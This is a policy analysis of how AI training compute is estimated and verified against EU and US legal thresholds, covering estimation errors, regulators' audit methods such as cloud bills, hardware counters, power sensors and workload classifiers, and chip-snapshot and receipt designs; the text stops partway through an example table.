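*EngGPT2* (2026) estimates a language model's training compute by multiplying the average speed measured in each phase by that phase's chip-hours. This works out to about 63 trillion FLOP/s per chip, a fifth of the A100's peak. The run used a quarter more chip-hours than Model B but performed about half as many operations. Under the Commission's assumptions for Model B, EngGPT2's total would have been 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP, on the other side of the legal threshold. Speed also varied by phase, averaging only about 25 trillion FLOP/s per chip during post-training.

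*Thomson* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained on B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. They applied the Commission's hardware formula with a separate utilisation for each stage, taken from measurements on a smaller model. Their estimate was 2.2 times what a uniform 30 percent would give. For the largest stages they used 85 and 56 percent. The 85 percent figure is so far above the normal range that they may have measured something other than model FLOP utilisation, perhaps the share of time the chips were busy. A chip can be busy the whole time while running well below its peak speed. The uncertainty has no legal effect here, because even at peak speed throughout, the chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the 10^25 threshold.

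The developers call the uniform 30 percent a "conservative" assumption, which it is for an engineer who doesn't want to exaggerate a cluster's performance. But the conservative choice for a regulator trying not to miss a model above the threshold is the one that gives the higher total.

### Other errors in the hardware estimate

Using the wrong peak speed from a chip's datasheet can double an estimate. For some chips, Nvidia lists both an ordinary, dense speed and a sparse speed that is twice as high. The sparse speed applies only if the developer has set half of the parameters to zero in a fixed pattern, which lets the chip skip half of the multiplications. For the H100, the sparse and dense speeds in a 16-bit format are about 1,979 and 989 trillion FLOP/s. Normal training is dense, so the Commission correctly uses 989 in its example with H100s.

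The number format can cause an error of the same size. Chips work faster in shorter formats, so the developer has to use the peak speed for the format the run used, and for each phase separately if the format changed. Developers know which formats they used, but outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, which was trained on a single Nvidia V100 for a week. Its developers did not report the format or whether they had used the chip's special units for matrix arithmetic, and this missing information alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

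Recomputing activations, which the Commission does not count, can raise a figure taken from counters on the chips by up to a third. It does not affect a figure based on model FLOP utilisation, because that measure is calculated from the number of tokens processed, which recomputation does not change. Two developers who both report "utilisation" can therefore be measuring different things, and the one who uses the chip's counters gets the higher total.

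If two jobs share a chip, Erben and colleagues advise developers to calculate with the peak speed of the smallest number format in use, even if training used a larger one. This could double the estimate when 16-bit training and 8-bit inference run on the same chip. They accept this because they prefer an overestimate, and they expect such cases to be rare in the largest runs, where the training job fills the chips' memory.

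Frequent hardware failures need not lower utilisation much. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something breaks about every half hour. During the training of Llama 3, failures every three hours lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1 percent. Failures also make the logs harder to handle, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages over the whole cluster instead of a record for each chip.

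### The comparison of 23 models

These errors can add up or cancel out, so it helps to compare the two methods' estimates for the same runs. The main published evidence comes from Erben and colleagues, who used 23 models from Epoch AI's database for which both estimates were possible. On average, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression of one set of estimates on the other had an R² of 0.897, where 1 would mean a perfect fit.

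The ratio of the higher estimate to the lower averages 1.4, with a spread of 0.68. Because this ratio cannot be less than 1, most pairs must be fairly close and a few must be more than a factor of two apart. The R² adds little reassurance. If one method always gave exactly twice the result of the other, the R² would be 1, but it would still be unclear whether a model with one estimate above the threshold and one below had crossed it. A high R² is also easy to get when the models range from very small to very large.

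Erben and colleagues would compare the geometric mean of the two estimates with the threshold, which reduces the difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18. They round this up to get their 20 percent limit for minor techniques. But 1.18 is only the distance between each estimate and the mean, and the true figure may be further away. If both estimates leave out the same stage of training, or if the utilisation figure came from the architecture, they can be close together and both be wrong.

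The experts also cite a 2022 finding by Jaime Sevilla and others that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, even when the estimator has to guess some of the inputs. Sevilla and Lennart Heim worked on both studies, so the 2025 result is better read as an update than as independent confirmation. The two results are also slightly inconsistent, since one standard deviation above the average of 1.4 is slightly more than two.

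A more basic limitation is that these estimates could be compared only because someone had published each model's chips, running time, parameters and tokens. A developer who publishes all that has little to hide, and most developers don't publish it. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40 percent of 3,876 leading models. It adds that Epoch AI reports the hardware for only 38 percent of the models it tracks. The figure of 1.4 therefore describes cooperative developers, and nobody has measured the gap for a developer with a reason to stay below a threshold.

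Epoch AI's current practice suggests that outsiders' estimates have much larger errors. Its database labels an estimate "confident" if the true value has a 90 percent chance of lying within a factor of three of it. For the next label, "likely", the factor is ten, and for "speculative" it is about 31. An estimate that lacks only a utilisation figure still counts as "confident".

When developers disclose too little for either formula, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. The two tested models closest to the European threshold were both below it, but the method put them above it. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24. A regulator could use such estimates to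 choose which models to ask about, but could hardly base a fine on them.

Organisations disagree about which formula is better. Epoch AI counts operations from the architecture when it can, because the hardware formula would require it to assume a utilisation rate. The Frontier Model Forum also considers the architecture method more precise, though it accepts both. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula to regulators because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. The disagreement is partly about who is calculating. A developer with full records can use either formula, while a regulator may find it easier to get chip-hours from a cloud company than a token count from a developer who considers that number a trade secret.

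### The range of doubt around 10^25

If the true total can be 30 percent above or below the reported one, a model reported at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have reached the threshold of 10^25, because 7.7 × 1.3 is about 10. A model reported at 1.43 × 10^25 could have only just reached it, because 1.43 × 0.7 is about 1. In the band between these two figures, a report does not establish which side of the threshold the model is on. The table gives the bands for larger errors and the number of models in the upper part of each, according to a list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025.

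| Possible error | Range of doubt (FLOP) | Listed models between 10^25 and the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the reported figure | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 | 6 of 25 |
| A factor of two | 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 of 25 |
| A factor of three | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | 14 of 25 |

The list contains 33 models that Epoch AI believed to be at or above the threshold, 25 of which have a compute figure. Another 22 models were probably below it, though Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above. Even on the tightest assumption, about a quarter of the models with a figure were too close to the threshold to classify. The true number in doubt was higher, because the table leaves out the models just under the threshold.

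Inflection-2.5's place on Epoch AI's list depends on a judgement about what its test scores imply. Inflection stated that it had trained the model with 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. But Inflection had reported 10^25 for the previous model, Inflection-2, and the new one performed better on a range of tests. Epoch AI therefore assumed that Inflection-2.5 had taken at least as much compute and listed it at 10^25. That assumption may well be right.

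The leading developers have since moved well past 10^25 FLOP, and forecasts help show how many smaller models will follow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) extrapolated growth in computing capacity and how developers had divided it between large and small models. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26, which leaves about 84 between the two thresholds. If these are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models just below 10^25 are about as common, about 23 models would fall in the 30 percent range and about 50 in the factor-of-two range. This rough calculation counts all models released by then, including old ones.

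If the true figure can differ from an estimate by 30 percent, a run estimated at between 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP could fall on either side of the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates growth of 4.6 times a year for the largest training run. At that rate, successive record runs pass through this range in about five months, and through the range for a factor-of-two error in about eleven. Runs in doubt will continue to come from developers just behind the leaders, who will reach 10^26 later and in greater numbers.

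Published counts probably understate the problem. Epoch AI's projection covers only notable models, such as those with high citation counts or more than a million users, and counts all post-trained versions of a base model as one. In 2023, only 44 of the 70 notable base models had a compute figure. Raising the European threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would reduce the number of models the law covers, but a different group of models would then fall within the range of doubt.

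### Who should bear the doubt

The European duty to notify depends on the provider's own estimate, so the public bears the risk of an underestimate and the provider bears the risk of an overestimate. A provider that estimates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify, even if the true total is 1.17 × 10^25. One that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 does, even if the true total is 7.7 × 10^24. A provider that contests its classification has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

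The freedom to choose a method makes this arrangement easier to exploit. A provider might have an architecture-based estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a hardware-based estimate of 1.19 × 10^25, which differ by the average gap in the comparison of 23 models. If the true total is 10^25, both estimates are within the permitted margin, and the provider can honestly submit the lower one and stay outside the rules. Erben and colleagues propose a duty to report both, which would at least let the Commission see the gap and might help it detect false reports.

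A regulator could instead act only if the lowest plausible total exceeds the threshold, much as traffic police subtract a tolerance from a speed reading. With a 30 percent error, the rules would then begin at a reported 1.43 × 10^25. This protects providers from duties they don't owe, but it rewards poor measurement, because a less precise estimate lets a provider report a higher total before the rules apply. With an error of a factor of two, they would begin only at 2 × 10^25.

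The opposite rule would require a notice whenever the highest plausible total exceeds the threshold. A provider with a 30 percent error would have to notify from 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while one that could show an error of only 5 percent could wait until 9.5 × 10^24. Providers would therefore benefit from measuring accurately. But the rule would also produce more notices about models that turn out to be below the threshold, which could strain a small regulator.

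Erben and colleagues consider the issue less pressing because compute thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten, so an estimate of 4 × 10^25 for a run of 2 × 10^25 does no harm. They are right about models well above the threshold. Close to it, an error also does little harm, because models on either side have similar capabilities, but the provider's costs can differ greatly depending on which side the model falls. This is a reason to treat notices differently from duties such as evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports. A notice with two estimates and a list of assumptions costs little, so the highest plausible total could trigger it. The other duties cost far more, and they could depend on the best estimate after the Commission has looked at the figures. The guidelines already partly do this by requiring early notice if the provider can foresee that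 the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold.

In California and New York, uncertainty about training compute favours the developer, because the state would normally have to prove a violation to impose a penalty. If a developer reports a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the state would have to prove that the true total was more than 11 percent higher. Two honest estimates of the same run usually differ by more than that.

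## Records and hardware readings: checking a declared total from outside

Suppose a developer trains a model on 16,000 rented Nvidia H100s for 30 days at 44 percent of peak speed. The true total is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer reports 9 × 10^24, half of that and just under the European threshold. The Commission doubts the figure. Current chips don't keep a tamper-proof count of their operations, so the Commission has to rely on documents, other companies' records and existing instruments.

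Some records and hardware readings give an amount of compute, such as 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Others show only whether a chip was training a model at a given moment. The dispute is about the amount, but the kind of work also matters because the law excludes much of the work that runs on the same chips.

### Comparing the developer's own figures

The AI Act already requires every provider of a general-purpose model to record its training compute, training time and energy consumption, and Article 91 lets the Commission request these records. Erben and colleagues propose that providers also report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate of training compute. They would treat a more than tenfold difference between the two as evidence of non-compliance.

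That test is much looser than the 30 percent accuracy the European Commission asks for in its guidelines. A report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with a 30 percent error means a true total of at most 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. The hypothetical developer's true total is far above that, but the developer could submit two estimates that differ by a factor of nine and still pass the experts' test.

Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a regulator applying a strict limit would accuse honest developers. This justifies allowing a difference of a factor of two or three, but not ten. The regulator could ask for an explanation whenever the figures differ by more than a factor of two, and accuse developers only when the gap is larger.

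The choice of limit hardly matters if a developer under-reports by half. If it halves only the architecture-based estimate, the two figures differ by a factor of two, which is ordinary, but the unaltered hardware-based figure would still show that the model is above the threshold. If it halves both, the figures agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison cannot detect fraud by itself, because the provider supplies every number.

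The inputs are more useful to an auditor than the totals. To halve a hardware-based estimate, the developer has to misstate the number of chips, the running time or the utilisation. A cloud company can confirm the first two. Utilisation is harder to check, and a claim of 22 percent instead of 44 would still be within the 20 to 60 percent that the experts consider typical.

### Bills and usage data from cloud companies

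A cloud company knows which chips a customer rented and for how long, because it charges for them. At their full speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s each, 16,000 H100s would perform 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, which is the most the developer could have done with them. At a utilisation of 20 to 60 percent, the total would be between 8.2 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes both the reported figure and the true one.

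The Commission can still use the bill to question the reported total. That total implies a utilisation of 22 percent, below Epoch AI's range of 30 to 50 percent for large runs. The developer might reply that half of the chip time went to evaluations, abandoned experiments or serving customers, none of which it has to count, but it would then have to show which jobs those were.

Upper bounds work best for showing that a developer stayed below the threshold. Even at peak speed, 3,500 H100s could perform only 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. The Commission could accept that a model trained on them for that long was below the threshold without knowing the utilisation, as long as the developer had no other chips.

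The obstacles are mostly legal and commercial. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand customer data from cloud companies, and about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. Some developers belong to the same company as their cloud supplier, so their bills are not independent evidence. The experts suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for the data and submits it as proof. Honest developers close to the threshold would have good reason to do this.

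The experts also discuss rules that would make cloud companies identify customers who have access to large amounts of compute, much as banks identify theirs to prevent money laundering. The 2023 American executive order contained such a rule for foreign customers. Such rules would help a regulator find developers who have declared nothing, but would add little to the audit of a run the regulator already knows about.

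### Counters that operators already log

Many operators log much more than rental time. Nvidia's management software for data centres reads counters on each chip, including one for the share of time the chip's matrix units are active. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) uses such readings from Perlmutter, a supercomputer with 1,792 GPU nodes. Administrators collect these readings and each chip's cumulative energy use every ten seconds, and users cannot change the interval. The dataset covers 75,703 jobs, so logging on this scale is already routine.

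*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) derives utilisation from two readings, matrix-unit activity and clock speed, without access to the customer's software. The matrix units do nearly all the arithmetic in training, so the share of time they are active, adjusted for clock speed, approximates the share of peak speed that the chip achieved. The bill does not include this figure. For the invented developer, average utilisation of 44 percent over the month gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the reported total.

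The developer could dispute this figure for several reasons. The regulator may have assumed the wrong number format. The counters include operations used to recompute activations and to run every other job on the chip, whether or not the law counts them. Hardware counters can also be noisy, so the Perlmutter study used only those that the centre's staff had validated.

Hardware readings are fairly independent when a cloud company collects them from a customer's chips, but a developer that monitors its own chips could change the numbers before handing them over.

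### Energy use

Energy is attractive as evidence because an inspector can measure it with a meter on the power cable, outside the developer's software. In principle, the inspector records the power draw over time and multiplies the energy used by the operations the chips perform per joule to estimate the total operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out this calculation and warns that the conversion is not straightforward. Chips also use power to move data and lose some through leakage, and their efficiency varies with temperature, cooling and wear.

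Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used per operation on an Nvidia A100. They ran matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, memory location and input values. Energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to 19.5, about 25 times as much. Most of the difference came from the number format. Within one 16-bit format, it still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because the values being multiplied affect how many transistors switch.

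Suppose the A100s in a cluster used 5 gigawatt-hours, or 1.8 × 10^13 joules. If they worked only in that 16-bit format, they performed between 8.2 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 operations. If the inspector doesn't know the format, the range is 9.2 × 10^23 to 2.3 × 10^25. Both ranges include 10^25, so the inspector can't tell whether the total was above it. In a real cluster, idle chips and cooling would add more uncertainty.

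Kimpson and his co-authors also calculated how much undeclared work could go unnoticed alongside a declared job. Energy sets one limit:

undeclared operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy of the cheapest operation

The other limit is the machine time that the declared job leaves free, and the lower of the two applies. In the worst case, an inspector with only a power meter could not rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity over the period. The figure can exceed 1 because it is a multiple of capacity in the declared number format, and chips are faster in some other formats. It falls to 0.059 if the inspector also has other kinds of access, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the observed conditions.

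For a cluster that could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in the period, with 8.4 × 10^24 of them declared, an inspector with only the meter could not exclude another 2.3 × 10^25. With the fullest access, the inspector could establish that the undeclared part was at most 1.2 × 10^24, and so the total was below 10^25. The precision of the energy method therefore depends mostly on what else the inspector is allowed to see.

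These numbers come from laboratory measurements that used the chip's own energy counter in place of an external meter. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work took place, which a meter cannot confirm. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) judged in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. That still seems right for ordinary grid data or a company's annual energy figures.

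### Test scores

Once a model is on the market, a regulator can test it without the developer's help. Because test scores tend to rise with training compute, the regulator can use them to estimate how much compute the model was trained with. Erben and colleagues suggest using these estimates for spot checks and to find models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

Epoch AI's estimates with this method were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, an error of that size would produce an estimate as low as 8.2 × 10^24 or as high as 4.0 × 10^25, so the method could not reliably detect a false report of 9 × 10^24.

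Better algorithms also bias the estimate upward. If they improve models as much as doubling compute every nine months would, a model nine months newer than those used to draw the curve will seem to have taken twice as much compute as it did. An accurate report would then appear to understate the total by half. Scores also vary with the wording of the questions, and a developer can raise them by training on similar tasks.

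### Whistleblowers

An employee who has seen the internal accounts can give a regulator the developer's own figure. No other outside source is as precise, and an insider may also know which jobs the developer left out of the total. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to violations of the Act, so employees who report a false total are protected against retaliation.

American financial regulators go further and pay for information. Wasil and colleagues describe a Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people received $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, a disclosure that led to a $415 million settlement.

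Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for verifying many kinds of claims. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers describes whistleblower protection as easy to introduce without technical research, though the point is about restrictions on AI research.

A regulator cannot count on employees to come forward when a declared total is false. A developer can share the true figure with only a few people, and silence from the staff doesn't show that a report is accurate. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews with employees, which would also give them a chance to speak if their employer tried to block other contact with the regulator.

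### Recognising training from hardware readings

The hypothetical developer's best excuse was that half of its chip time went to other work. A regulator could test that claim if hardware readings showed what the chips were doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, memory use, temperature and clock speed. Their software took each reading once a second without measurably slowing the chips or exposing the model or its data. Rahman works at MIRI, which has proposed a treaty that would need such checks.

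The experiments covered nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the A100, H100, H200 and B200, in machines with up to eight chips. They used about 117 chip-hours in total.

| Work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867, of which 421 in disguise | Image classifiers; language models of up to 70 billion parameters |
| Inference | 352 | Language models of up to 671 billion parameters; speech recognition; image generation |
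| Other | 185 | Scientific simulations; cryptocurrency mining; video processing; idle chips |

For each 30-second window, the software calculates 166 statistics, such as averages, variability and repeating patterns. A random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, then labels the window as training or not. On runs it had not learned from, its labels were correct 98.2 percent of the time. It recognised 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others.

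Patterns over time matter because a reading from a single moment can be misleading. In a separate test on the H100, Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 non-training configurations. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range typical of training.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. Trained on eight chip models and tested on the ninth, it was more than 99 percent accurate whichever model was left out, as long as nobody had disguised the work. A regulator could therefore use one classifier at many sites.

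A false-alarm rate of 3 percent is still high for continuous monitoring. A chip running only inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day, out of 2,880 windows. If 1 percent of the windows in a data centre were training, only about a quarter of the flagged windows would actually be training. Requiring many flagged windows in a row would help, unless one type of harmless work regularly resembles training. False alarms matter less for a declared run, because the inspector already knows when and where to look.

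Disguise is a more serious limit. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguises, which were new to the classifier and designed by people who knew how it worked. The classifier did much better when disguised training ran on several chips at once, detecting at least 99.6 percent of it. That is encouraging for large runs, but the experiments used at most eight chips, while the invented run used 16,000. They also covered only Nvidia hardware.

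The result also depends on the readings being reported honestly. A cloud provider can collect them through a system its customer doesn't control, but a developer with its own data centre could falsify them. The sensor itself seems accurate. Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's power reading with a plug-in meter on one desktop computer, and in ordinary use each extra watt in the chip's reading corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall.

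### Sensors outside the chip

An inspector who doesn't trust the operator's readings could install a separate sensor. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Kimpson trained a detector to recognize declared inference and idling and flag anything else. In the main test, it found all 188 periods of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson also cites an earlier experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a classifier identified training from such readings with 97 percent accuracy.

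The same false-alarm rate would mean about 1,800 alarms an hour on 16,000 chips, although the rate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm. The test used a small model of 168 million parameters. The detector also needs complete and reliable recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the detector was in alarm 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle. Other flaws in the recordings can make the detector miss training.

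A single meter for an entire data centre would be much cheaper than thousands of probes. During large training runs, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the hardest disguise they tried, it found at least 87 percent of runs over a full day.

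Nobody has yet tested this detector on power data from a real data centre. It also responds to the rhythm rather than to training itself, so other workloads with a similar cycle will trigger it.

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that recognising workloads from power use would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to hide them. The new experiments show that the method works well for ordinary training and for many disguises on a small scale. But a state would have far more time and hardware than any of these researchers, so the 2024 judgement could still be right.

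### From "this is training" to an amount

None of the classifiers gives a total number of operations. A classifier can correctly label a chip as "training" all month whether the chip runs at 20 percent of its peak speed or 60 percent, but the chip performs three times as many operations at the higher speed.

| Method | What it supplies | Would it expose a report of half the true total? |
|---|---|---|
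| Comparing two estimates | An amount, from the developer | No, if the developer halves both |
| Cloud bills | An upper bound on the amount | Not alone, but they can show an oddly low utilisation |
| Matrix-unit counters | An amount for all work on the chips | Yes, if the regulator also knows the number format and which work was training |
| Total energy use | A rough amount | Rarely, without much more access |
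| Test scores | A rough amount | No |
| Whistleblowers | Either, depending on what they know | Yes, if they have seen the figures |
| Classifiers of hardware readings | Whether a chip was training | Not alone |

The most promising combination is a classifier and the matrix-unit counters. If half of the invented developer's chip time went to serving customers, a classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would label about 51 percent of the windows as training. If all of it went to training, the share would be about 99 percent, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. The regulator could then multiply the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the measured utilisation to get about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

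Hardware readings can be used to check a declared total only if someone stored them during the run. If the Commission becomes suspicious six months later, it can no longer measure the power draw. Requiring cloud companies to keep the counter readings they already collect would probably help these audits more than a better classifier would.

These checks would still miss smaller errors. A developer that reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 1.05 × 10^25 understates the total by only about 10 percent, while recomputed activations alone can raise a counter reading by a third. Classifiers also can't identify which model a chip is training. The Commission excludes the training of reward models and distillation teachers, but this looks like any other training on the chips, and only the developer's job records can show how much of it there was.

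## Designs and proofs: chips and logs that attest to compute

Job records show which operations went into which model, but the developer writes them and can rewrite them before an inspector arrives. Since 2023, researchers have proposed hardware and procedures that would expose such a rewrite. Nearly all use hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a slightly different file gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore give an inspector a file's hash today while keeping the file secret. If the inspector asks for the file next year, the developer has to produce exactly that file.

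### Weight snapshots and training records

An early design, on which several later ones draw, comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The title refers to a language model from 2022. The design has four steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. Weights are the model's parameters. The chip stores a hash of the copy, and the developer keeps the copy itself.
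2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the code and settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors draw chips at random from a register of AI chips and their owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to supply a transcript that leads to those weights. The inspectors have a few short segments of it re-run and compare the results with the recorded weights.

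The snapshots have to be taken at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each one. A snapshot identifies a run because the code, the data and the starting values almost completely determine the weights, so it should be very hard to find a second believable training history that ends in the same millions of weights. Once the inspectors accept a transcript, they know the model's size and the number of tokens, so they can calculate the training compute from the architecture without guessing the utilisation.

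Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspectors re-run only segments. They also have to accept small differences from the original results, because hardware-level noise makes repeated runs diverge.

### How many chips to inspect

The inspectors need to find only one chip with a snapshot from the forbidden part of a run. Suppose an owner has C chips, each of which can perform a operations per day. A run of H operations that lasts T days then occupies at least H/(aT) of them. If each chip takes f snapshots a day on average and the inspectors come every m days, the chance that one randomly chosen chip provides evidence is

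q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fm))

The first factor is the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run. The second is the chance that such a chip has stored at least one snapshot. The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − q)^n, so to catch the run with probability p, the inspectors need

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

inspections over the T days.

Shavit rounds the H100's speed to 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a year-long run needs 317 chips to reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, with one snapshot every ten days and an inspection round every 30 days, the chance q that inspecting one chip reveals the run is about 0.0032 × 0.95, or 0.003. A 90 percent chance of detection then requires inspecting 763 chips over the year, which is about 63 per round and fewer than 1 percent of the total.

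The calculation assumes that the developer's chips run at peak speed, which is the hardest case for the inspectors. At 40 percent of that speed, the same training run would occupy 793 chips, and about 305 inspections would be enough.

The number of inspections needed is proportional to the number of chips and inversely proportional to the size of the training run. Shavit calculates that detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's treaty, would require ten times as many inspectors.

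The guarantee is weaker near the threshold, because a snapshot from the first 10^25 FLOP of a run can't show that the run crossed it. The developer could have stopped there. The 90 percent chance of detection therefore applies only to runs of at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which use another 10^25 FLOP above the threshold. For a run of 1.2 × 10^25, the same 763 inspections a year would give only about a 37 percent chance. Inspectors could put half the threshold into the formula, but this would double the number of inspections and bring lawful runs under suspicion. Shavit argues that missing runs less than a factor of two over the threshold may matter little, because the additional compute improves a model only slightly. That is a fair point about danger, but a regulator would still have to decide whether a model at 1.2 × 10^25 has legal duties.

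### Spreading a run over more chips

A developer might try to avoid detection by using many chips for a short time each, so that most of them never take a snapshot. Shavit proves that this does not work. For a fixed amount of compute, the chance that one inspection finds evidence is proportional to

(1 − e^(−ft)) / t

where t is the number of days that each chip works on the run. This expression gets larger as t gets smaller, so using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. The published proof contains a mistake in one derivative, but the result holds.

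A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 116,000 chip-days on H100s at full speed. If the developer used 3,858 chips for 30 days, about 3,670 of them would have at least one snapshot. If it used ten times as many chips for three days each, only 26 percent would have one, but that is about 10,000 chips. The chips take about 11,600 snapshots in both cases, but in the second case the snapshots are spread over more chips for the inspectors to find.

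The opposite strategy, using fewer chips for longer, helps the developer only a little. Each inspection is less likely to detect the run, but the inspectors have more time to find it. According to Shavit's calculations, the chance of detection falls by less than 5 percent even if the run takes 100 times as long.

The theorem assumes that every chip takes snapshots at the same random rate, that the developer cannot erase them, and that inspectors choose at random from all the chips that took part, after the run has ended. The proof also treats total chip-time as fixed, so it ignores the efficiency a developer may lose by spreading the work. Shavit gives the proof for runs that fit within one inspection period and states that it extends to longer ones.

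The assumption that inspectors choose from all the chips is the easiest to break. If ten owners have 100,000 chips each and split the run equally, and the inspectors visit only one of them, 763 inspections give a 21 percent chance of detection. Visiting all ten at the same rate brings the chance back to 90 percent, but takes 7,630 inspections. The sample also leaves out chips missing from the register, older chips without the necessary security features, and chips that the inspectors exempt because their owners use them for climate models and other scientific work.

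### False transcripts

Re-running segments is the least secure step. A developer could falsely claim that a snapshot shows a model's random starting values, before any training. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights, to keep every part below the threshold. Shavit proposes preventing both by requiring developers to generate the starting values with a known random-number program and a short seed, so that an inspector can reproduce them.

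Developers could also hand over hashes of their settings and data before training begins. How to do this for reinforcement learning is unclear, because the model produces much of its data during the run. Researchers have fooled earlier replay schemes, and Shavit left the design of a provably secure one as an open problem.

The design also needs a computing cluster that both sides trust, where the developer can load its secret data for the re-run without risking a leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between rival states. Inspectors would have to trust the chipmaker too, because it writes and signs the firmware. Taking snapshots would slow training somewhat, and developers would have to store full copies of the weights, each of which may take up terabytes. Shavit did not build the system or measure its overhead, but noted that developers would accept 1 percent much more readily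 than 20 percent.

### Receipts for operations

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting operations as they happen instead of reconstructing them later. A small second computer, the guarantee processor, would sit next to each AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. Whenever the chip passed on a result, the guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt for the FLOP used to produce it. Tracing the receipts back to the random starting values would give the total FLOP for the finished model.

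Adding up the receipts would count some work several times, because the chips in a cluster constantly exchange results. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of the same series, solve this with a log that has a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data. A chip sends its log with each result, and the receiving chip copies any entries it lacks. Where both logs have an entry for the same chip, the receiving chip keeps the higher number instead of adding the two.

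Suppose three chips, A, B and C, work on one model. The table compares this method with a single running total that each chip passes on. Its figures are in units of 10^18 FLOP.

| Step | Log after the step | Total from the log | Single running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 4 units | A 4 | 4 | 4 |
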